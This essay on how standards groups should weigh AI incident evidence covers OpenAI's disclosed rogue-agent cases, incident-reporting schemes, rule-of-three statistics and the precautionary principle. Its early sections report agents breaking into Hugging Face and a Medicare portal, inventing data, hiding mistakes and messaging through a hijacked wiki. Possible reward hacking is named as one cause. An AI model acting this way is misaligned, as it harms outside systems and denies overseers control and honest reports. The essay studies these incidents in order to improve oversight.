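The largest set of incident reports from a single AI developer comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September it began to publish other cases of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 by 16 October. The agents had entered systems without permission, invented data, hidden their mistakes or exchanged messages through channels they weren't supposed to use. Most of the events happened in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

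OpenAI's reports are useful evidence because they record how the agents behaved as well as what they damaged. In one case, an agent collecting public statistics bypassed a government website's access controls after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A requirement that agents stop and ask when they have such doubts would be based on a specific event.

Investigators may still disagree about the cause, and therefore about the remedy. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, suspects that automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would support a requirement on how companies train models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), however, reports that many security experts said basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI acted on both accounts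 by improving its grading, tightening its security and cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. If the incidents stop, it will be hard to tell which change stopped them.

The cases also show an ambiguity in the strict rule. Many of them happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models, so a group that read "in real use" literally could exclude them, along with the laboratory test on a dummy database. That would be a mistake where the agent reached somebody else's systems, as it did with Hugging Face, because those systems were in real use. A group could sensibly count a failure during testing whenever it affects people or systems outside the test, but it would have to write that into its admission rule.

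OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* also limits what gets recorded, because it covers only misalignment, which means roughly that a model does something its developers or users did not want. A payment network could collapse while every agent on it followed its instructions, and there would be no misalignment to report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a similar limit. By June 2026 it contained 44 cases, and in all of them an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. A search of both records for support for Requirement C would probably find nothing, even if many networks had come close to failing.

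### The Medicare portal breach

An incident can support a requirement only after somebody notices and reports it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

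| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who could cite the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | OpenAI and the agency |
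| By 24 September | The press reports the breach | Everybody |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document the breach and another four to report it. The agency added further delays, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

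For about four weeks, then, OpenAI could decide whether any outside standards group learned of this incident. The delay may not have changed any group's decision, because the Hugging Face breach was already public and supported much the same requirements. But if the Medicare breach had been the first of its kind, a group that followed the strict rule would have had to reject a requirement even though OpenAI already had the evidence for it.

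OpenAI's new framework shortens part of this delay. Any employee may flag a case, and Fried and Sabin report that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, take longer, and the Medicare breach would presumably have been one of them. A publication deadline also can't help while the company is unaware of the event. All four cases that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September.

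The framework is also voluntary, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that this leaves OpenAI free to withhold cases. OpenAI had recently withheld one in which its agents took over a German-language coding wiki and used it as a message board. Outside researchers documented more than 15,000 of the agents' edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

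That reason makes some sense under the strict rule, which admits a requirement after a single case, so a second adds nothing. But anyone who wants to know how often a failure recurs needs the repeat cases too. If a developer publishes only one example of each kind of failure, readers can't tell the common failures from the rare ones.

Existing law would not have required the disclosure. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far don't cover such events. OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki takeover doesn't clearly fit either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

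### The SAFE proposal

An industry coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, wants to build something closer to the aviation system. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to its proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others, wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the proposal on 4 August and cited NASA's system as a model. SAFE's analysts would notify affected organisations, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and turn their findings into guidance that others can test. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the coalition has more than 120 organisations and that participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them.

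An incident is hard to use as evidence without records of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the possible causes of an agent's failure into the system itself, such as its training data; its circumstances, such as hidden instructions from an attacker; and its reasoning, such as a misread request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. Good logs therefore supply evidence for other requirements too, so the incident record for Requirement B, the common log format, doesn't reflect its full value.

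The SAFE draft lists nine categories of evidence that organisations must preserve, including prompts, permissions and human approvals. TinyFish argues that this list determines which incidents exist, because institutions can't see an event that leaves none of the listed traces. That goes a little too far, since outsiders found the wiki takeover without any such list. But they found it because the agents had left thousands of edits on a public website. If an agent misbehaves inside a bank's own systems, only the bank can see the traces.

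SAFE's incentives look weaker than those of NASA's system. TinyFish notes that reports would go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent third party, and that no regulator has promised leniency to companies that come forward. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance and a process that no single company controls, so the alliance could still fix the first problem as it revises the draft. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. Without them, SAFE would miss many of the failures that developers see first.

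Confidentiality also makes the strict rule harder to apply. Companies will probably report more if their reports stay secret, but an outside standards group can't cite a secret report. NASA deals with this by removing identifying details from reports before publishing them. That is harder with AI, because so few companies build the leading models that a description of an unusual failure may identify the developer. SAFE could instead confirm that a failure had occurred, and how many times, without publishing the report, but a standards group would then have to trust SAFE's analysts.

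Any group that adopts the strict rule must therefore decide whose records it will accept. If it accepts only incidents that the company involved has confirmed, a company can help block a proposed requirement it dislikes by staying silent. The companies that disclose most will also supply most of the evidence for new requirements, which may then fit their products' failures better than those of other companies' products. Accepting the findings of journalists and independent researchers gives companies less control over the evidence, but mainly for failures that happen in public. The early signs of a shared-model failure in a payment network would appear in the private logs of banks and model developers, and each might see only its own part of the failure.

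## What a record without incidents shows

A standards group may search every record available to it and find no case of the failure that a proposed requirement addresses. The strict rule then excludes the requirement unless somebody has built a system that meets it. Some members may go further and conclude that the requirement is unnecessary.

To reach that conclusion, the group first infers from the empty record that the failure is rare, then infers from its rarity that the requirement isn't worth having. The second inference depends on how much harm one failure does. The first depends mainly on how much exposure the record covers, and a short calculation shows which failure rates a given amount of exposure can rule out.

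### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 runs without irreversibly deleting anybody's data. Assume that every run has the same small chance *p* of such a deletion, and that the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were high, a long clean record would be very unlikely. We can therefore look for the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

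(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been less than a 5% chance of *n* runs without a failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval and the shortcut the rule of three. It works well when *n* is above about 30.

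For the agent, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000 runs. At a million runs a day, that would allow up to 300 deletions a day. Users would also complete 10,000 runs in less than 15 minutes, so the record covers only a small fraction of the expected use.

The 300 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, since the true rate could be zero. Drug-safety specialists use 3/*n* to assign a frequency to some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this method can make a side effect look more common than it is. A group that treated every upper limit as an expected rate would be most alarmed by the failures that had been tested least, and would admit far too much.

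The 95% confidence level is also a convention. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50% it becomes 0.7. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

### Failures too rare to test for

The amount of incident-free use needed to show that a system is safe enough grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for self-driving cars was no higher, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

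That calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the cars do sometimes kill people, the developer has to wait for about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and it would take even longer if the cars were safer.

Aviation regulators use a much lower rate for the most serious failures, one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate, or about 342,000 years for a single system. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy of such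 a system fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running.

| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean exposure needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 deletions in 10,000 agent runs | 10,000 runs | Under 15 minutes at a million runs a day |
| Human drivers' rate of reported injuries | About 3.9 million miles | About two months for 100 cars |
| Human drivers' rate of deaths | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
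| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years for one system |

Developers usually fix faults as they find them in testing, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can still take too long. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. They extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

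Fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Almost any test would miss a given fault of that kind, but a system with many such faults could still fail fairly often.

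Looking back at their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that faster computers now let engineers simulate much longer tests, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also denied ever proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

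### How aviation regulators do without the record

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" without testing an airliner for 342,000 years. The term means a rate of about one failure per billion flight hours or less.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

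A manufacturer can reach such a number by combining rates it can measure. Suppose a component fails once in a million flight hours, and one time in a thousand its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the two failures are independent, both will be out of action about once in a billion hours. The manufacturer can test the first rate with a few million hours of operation and the second with a few thousand checks of the backup.

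The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. The FAA expects manufacturers to look for anything that could disable both at once, such as a burst tyre, a fire in a shared compartment or the same maintenance error on both units. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. A low calculated probability is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

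This method works poorly for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers have tried having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team. For Requirement C, the payment-network proposal, a backup agent built on the same model would offer little protection against a fault in that model.

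Complex systems have too many possible states to test, so the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined development process and requires more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini objected to an earlier version of this approach because it demanded an extremely low failure rate and then accepted evidence that couldn't establish one. The FAA's main defence is that aircraft approved this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That defence is reasonable for aviation because it draws on decades of flights, but a new kind of system has no such record to support its development methods.

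### Updating on a clean record

The rule of three uses nothing except the record. A group usually knows more than that, and Bayes' theorem lets it combine the record with what it believed beforehand. The group needs two quantities:

- *h*, the probability it gave to the hazard before looking at the record;
- *c*, the chance that the record would be clean so far even if the hazard were real.

If the hazard doesn't exist, the record is certain to be clean. The probability that the hazard is real, given a clean record, is therefore

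*hc* / (*hc* + 1 − *h*)

Requirement C provides an example, with invented figures. Suppose the group thinks there is a 20% chance that a payment network would collapse if all the agents built on one model failed together. Because agents still make few payments, the group puts the chance of a clean record at 95% even for a network with this weakness, and at 100% for a network without it. A clean record then lowers the probability of the weakness from 20% to about 19% (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.80)).

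If agents had instead carried most of the network's traffic for many years, a real weakness would very likely have appeared. The group might then set *c* at 10%, and the same clean record would lower the probability of a weakness to about 2.4%.

Members who disagree about the starting 20% can still agree on what the record adds, because a clean record multiplies the odds of the hazard by *c*, whatever those odds were. When *c* is close to 1, neither side should change its mind much, and a member who cites the clean record against C is mostly restating a prior belief. If the collapse could happen only after agents have taken over much of the traffic, *c* is exactly 1 and the record so far is no evidence.

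Littlewood and Strigini applied the same reasoning to software that has run for some time without failing. An observer who starts with no information about its failure rate should give it a 50% chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but a 95% chance of lasting only about another 53. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, must more or less believe before testing that the software is that reliable. They would do better to examine the reasons for that belief, such as a simple design or good results from similar systems, than to test for a few more hours.

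### The shuttle flights before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the disaster to argue that repeated success can give engineers a false sense of security. The paper counts only Challenger's nine earlier successful launches. The shuttle programme as a whole had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle.

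Even 24 successful flights could rule out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight, by the exact version of the rule of three. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, or about one in 68. If the risk had been at that level from the start, a clean record over the first 24 flights would still have been likely, with a probability of about 70%.

Whether the shuttle's record was clean also depended on what counted as a failure. NASA had lost no shuttles before Challenger in 1986, but on several earlier flights hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. NASA kept flying partly because the seals had held. Anyone who counted seal damage as a failure would have had evidence of incidents well before 1986.

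The last launch also took place in much colder weather than any before it, and cold makes rubber seals less able to close a gap. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching, but managers overruled them. The earlier flights were weak evidence about a launch at that temperature.

### Changes, shared faults and missing reports

AI agents can change more than the shuttle did between flights. A developer may replace the underlying model, add a tool or give the agent access to live data for the first time. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that a repair may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. The FAA expects anyone who modifies an approved aircraft to at least assess whether the existing safety analysis still applies.

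A group reviewing an agent could begin by counting only the runs since its last major change. If 9,000 of the 10,000 clean runs used an older model, the remaining 1,000 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. This rule is probably too strict when the new version closely resembles the old one, but it is a sensible starting point because nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two versions are.

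Shared causes can reduce the exposure much further. Suppose that agents on a payment network make a billion payments in a year without a collapse. If the danger is that a faulty update or an outage at the model's provider stops every agent on the same day, the year amounts to something closer to 365 independent tests, one for each day, than to a billion. By the rule of three, the daily risk could still be as high as 3/365, or about three collapses a year. More payments per day would not lower that limit.

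Failures may also go unreported. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey that found no burglaries, which is much more reassuring if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did. A group that can estimate the share of failures that reach the record can easily correct for the rest. If only one in ten does, the limit on the true rate is ten times higher, and the agent with 10,000 apparently clean runs could be deleting data 3,000 times a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The same question applies to agents, since the Medicare portal breach stayed out of the public record for about three months.

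A successful defence can also produce a clean record. If an agent asks for confirmation before every irreversible deletion and no user loses data, that doesn't show the confirmation step is unnecessary. Better evidence would be how often users refused a deletion, and whether those deletions would have destroyed anything important. A low count of prompt-injection incidents, in which hidden text hijacks an agent, could mislead for the same reason.

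### What a long record can rule out

Where these problems are small, supporters of the strict rule can fairly reply that agents can accumulate exposure far faster than aircraft. Suppose an agent completes 100 million runs of varied work without a significant change, and an automatic log would catch every irreversible deletion. If the log contains none, the limit falls to 3 in 100 million. At a million runs a day, that is at most about 11 deletions a year, compared with 300 a day under the shorter record. If a typical deletion would mean the loss of an afternoon's work, the group could reasonably reject Requirement A on this evidence, provided that the agent had been running without a confirmation step.

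Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without injuries or crashes would be enough to show that self-driving cars have an acceptable rate of either, although they warned that real cars would have some failures. Showing an acceptable rate of deaths would take 275 million miles without one, but a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive that far in about six weeks. This evidence is more useful to a regulator reviewing cars already on the road than to one deciding whether to allow them there.

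Very large records can even support claims of extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite the American telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, though they note that this was before a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T traced the outage to a flaw in new software that many of its switches shared. When one switch reset itself, its signals could make neighbouring switches reset too, and the resets spread across the long-distance network. Years of good service had been strong evidence that individual switches rarely failed on their own, but much weaker evidence about failures caused by a new fault reaching many switches at once, which Requirement C addresses.

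## What precaution demands

A group that cannot rule out a collapse of the payment network still has to decide whether to admit Requirement C. People who would admit it anyway often appeal to the precautionary principle, which says roughly that it is better to be safe than sorry. Countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 to guide how they regulated pollutants, and it has since spread through environmental law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the principle also obliges states to act on the risk of human extinction from AI.

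People who invoke the principle can mean very different things by it. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson proposed that every version has the same three parts. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, summarise them:

- a damage condition, which describes the harm that an activity might cause;
- a knowledge condition, which sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm;
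- a remedy, which may be anything from more research to a ban.

Changing any part produces a different principle, so two people who both support "precaution" may disagree about nearly every case.

| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
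| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects on health or the environment | A scientific evaluation that identifies the danger but cannot settle the risk | Proportionate measures, open to review |
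| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Whatever would avoid the catastrophe |

Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference, a government may decline to act because a measure costs too much, but it may not delay merely because scientists are unsure.

The Wingspread statement, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for action and puts the burden on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity to show that it is safe. This need not mean proving safety with certainty, which nobody could do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the burden as evidence up to some threshold, and notes that it changes who has a reason to investigate. A company that must show its product is safe will study it, while one that can sell until somebody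 proves harm may prefer not to. But the statement doesn't set that threshold, and Turner and Hartzell point out that it also doesn't settle who should take the precautions or pay for them.

The European Commission's guidance of 2000 is closer to an administrative procedure. Officials begin with as complete a scientific evaluation as they can get. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should review the measures as new data arrive. The Commission explicitly rejected the aim of reducing risk to zero.

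### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His main target was a strong version, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The argument has two premises:

1. The strong version rules out any option that carries such a risk.
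2. Every option carries such a risk, including regulation and doing nothing.

The strong version of the precautionary principle therefore rules out every option, so nobody can act on it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they focus on one danger and ignore the dangers of guarding against it.

A dispute over bacon shows the problem with the strong version of the precautionary principle. Meat producers use nitrites to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can react in the body to form substances known to cause cancer. The strong version would forbid selling bacon with nitrites because of the cancer risk and forbid removing them because of botulism.

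Weaker versions avoid this contradiction, but Sunstein considered them trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. His critics reply that most official versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. They also cite many cases in which industries or governments did use the lack of final proof as a reason to wait.

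The strict rule excludes any requirement that has no deployment evidence, even one meant to prevent a catastrophic failure. That looks like the kind of delay the Rio Declaration was meant to prevent, which suggests that even the weak version of the precautionary principle isn't trivial. Supporters of the strict rule can reasonably reply that the declaration covers only cost-effective measures, and that it's hard to tell whether a safeguard is cost-effective if nobody has built one.

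### Restricting the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) answered Sunstein by limiting when the precautionary principle applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious if applied everywhere. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

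Gardiner therefore allowed maximin only under four conditions:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Buying insurance is his everyday example. The premium is a modest loss, while an uninsured fire could ruin a family.

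In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that imposes little burden and reliably prevents a catastrophe. Gardiner's conditions give little help in the hard cases, where the precaution is burdensome or might fail.

Steel answers with a consistency test, under which a version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. When several precautions pass, his efficiency test favours the least burdensome. Users of the principle may adjust the knowledge condition, which sets the standard of proof, until the principle gives consistent advice, but they should choose the least demanding condition that achieves this. Otherwise they could set the standard so high that uncertainty again became a reason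 for endless delay.

In the bacon case, suppose the version of the precautionary principle in use is "avoid anything that scientific evidence links to a fatal disease". A ban on nitrites fails the consistency test because it would expose people to botulism, which can also be fatal. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a compound related to vitamin C, which blocks the reaction that forms cancer-causing substances. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reports that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of these substances. This remedy passes the test because it also kept the protection against botulism.

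Steel's test deals well with Sunstein's paradox, but it covers only side effects that somebody has thought of. If the designers of reinforced cockpit doors had applied the test to the risk of a pilot locking out a colleague, they might have paired the doors with a rule requiring two crew members in the cockpit at all times.

### The argument from ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, and his co-authors defended a strong version in 2014, but only for ruin, by which they meant harm on a very large scale from which there is no recovery. Their reasoning uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* independent exposures is

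1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 1% annual risk of ruin becomes a 63% chance over a century and more than 99% over 500 years. As long as the annual risk stays the same, the cumulative chance approaches certainty. The benefits of each exposure can't make up for this, because ruin also ends the benefits. Taleb and his co-authors concluded that society should refuse such risks even when each one looks small, and they applied the argument to genetically modified crops.

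The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on the risk recurring at a similar level, and the risk may fall if people learn from each exposure. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance of ruin stays below 2% however long the exposure lasts.

The total risk also depends on the time span. A constant risk of one in a million a year adds up to only about 0.1% over a thousand years. That may still be too high if human survival is at stake, but it is not near-certain ruin.

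Another mistake is to treat doubt about whether a danger exists as a new risk each year. If there is a 20% chance that a payment network has a hidden weakness, running it for longer can't raise the chance of a collapse from that weakness above 20%, because in the other 80% of cases there is no weakness to expose. Many disputes about new technology involve this kind of doubt. Scientists may be unsure whether a modified crop could ever cause a global disaster, but planting it a thousand times doesn't create a thousand independent chances of one.

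The ruin argument gives little support to Requirement C. A collapse of one country's payment network could do enormous damage, but engineers could restart it. Repeated exposure still matters for recoverable disasters, since a 1% annual risk of collapse becomes a 26% risk of at least one collapse over 30 years. The group could compare that risk with the cost of preventing it, which would make no sense if the harm were unlimited.

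### How plausible a threat must be

A more basic objection is that people can imagine a catastrophe from almost anything. Manson raised this objection to the catastrophe principle, which requires only that a disaster be possible. Turner and Hartzell compare his point to a reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that God might instead punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Likewise, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, so the mere possibility of catastrophe is as much a reason against the precaution as for it.

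Defenders of the principle usually reply that a harm must meet a minimum standard of plausibility. Gardiner asks for realistic outcomes. UNESCO's version, which New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces, covers harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". The philosopher David Resnik would judge a feared outcome as scientists judge a new hypothesis, by asking whether it is precise, fits existing knowledge, explains things well and resembles something that has happened before. For Resnik, plausible doesn't mean probable, so a threat can qualify before anyone can estimate its likelihood.

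Frances Kelsey's question about thalidomide in pregnancy would have met this standard, because a drug that damaged adults' nerves might plausibly harm a developing child.

A safety group could apply the standard by asking for a chain of events in which each step has either happened somewhere or follows from a known feature of the system. C meets this test fairly well. A shared fault has already spread across a network, in the 1990 telephone outage. The step from failing agents to a collapsed payment network is less certain, but Davidovic and Tourpe's account of correlated agents suggests how it could begin. By contrast, a proposal that agents stop work during solar eclipses, in case an eclipse makes them conspire, has no such chain.

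Turner and Hartzell warn that a group can set the threshold too high. If people must know a great deal about a threat before it counts, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases its supporters wanted it for. Steel adds that a threshold doesn't answer Sunstein's objection, because the remedy's side effects may be plausible too. A group needs a plausibility test to dismiss fantasies and a consistency test to compare the remaining dangers.

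### Two American rulings on lead and benzene

American courts have had to decide how much an agency must know before it acts. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed it to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers, including the Ethyl Corporation, argued that the agency had to prove that lead from petrol had already harmed people.

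In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a danger is a threat of harm, so an agency can find one before the harm occurs. He also held that the required probability falls as the possible harm becomes more serious. The EPA could rely on incomplete and conflicting studies as long as it explained its conclusions rationally.

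The agency's precaution worked as a kind of experiment, producing better evidence than the agency had when it acted. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

The Supreme Court took a stricter approach in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high concentrations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

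Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly wouldn't count, but a reasonable person might well think a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour did. He didn't require exact figures, and he let the agency use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. OSHA assessed the risk and issued the same limit again in 1987. The ruling therefore delayed the rule for seven years, which harmed workers if OSHA was right about the danger, but it also made the rule much better supported.

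The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were interpreting different laws. Both concerned substances that had already injured people at higher doses, and the agencies were extrapolating from those injuries to lower exposures. Supporters of C have no past collapse to extrapolate from. They could probably still make the kind of argument Wright accepted, based on the severity of the harm and the known mechanism. But they would struggle to meet Stevens's test while agents make so few payments, because the present risk is probably small.

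### Evidence on false alarms

Critics often say that precaution produces many rules against dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They compared each case with the findings of international scientific panels or, where no such findings existed, with national reviews and journal articles.

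A case counted as a false alarm if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk didn't exist. Only four cases qualified.

| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
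| Remedy would create or increase another risk | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

This is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Some included acid rain and ozone depletion, both real hazards. While preparing an earlier volume on neglected warnings, the agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but it received no suitable ones.

The review doesn't show that 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken, because its cases were not a random sample and most came from a few books by critics. An unnecessary rule that nobody complained about in print would not appear. If half of the 32 undecided cases led to regulation and prove harmless, the number of false alarms will rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner also acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

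The review also concludes that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. It can't establish this, since the cases in the agency's earlier volume were chosen because somebody had ignored a warning. A "real risk" also doesn't show that a regulation was worthwhile, because the danger may have been too small to need a rule.

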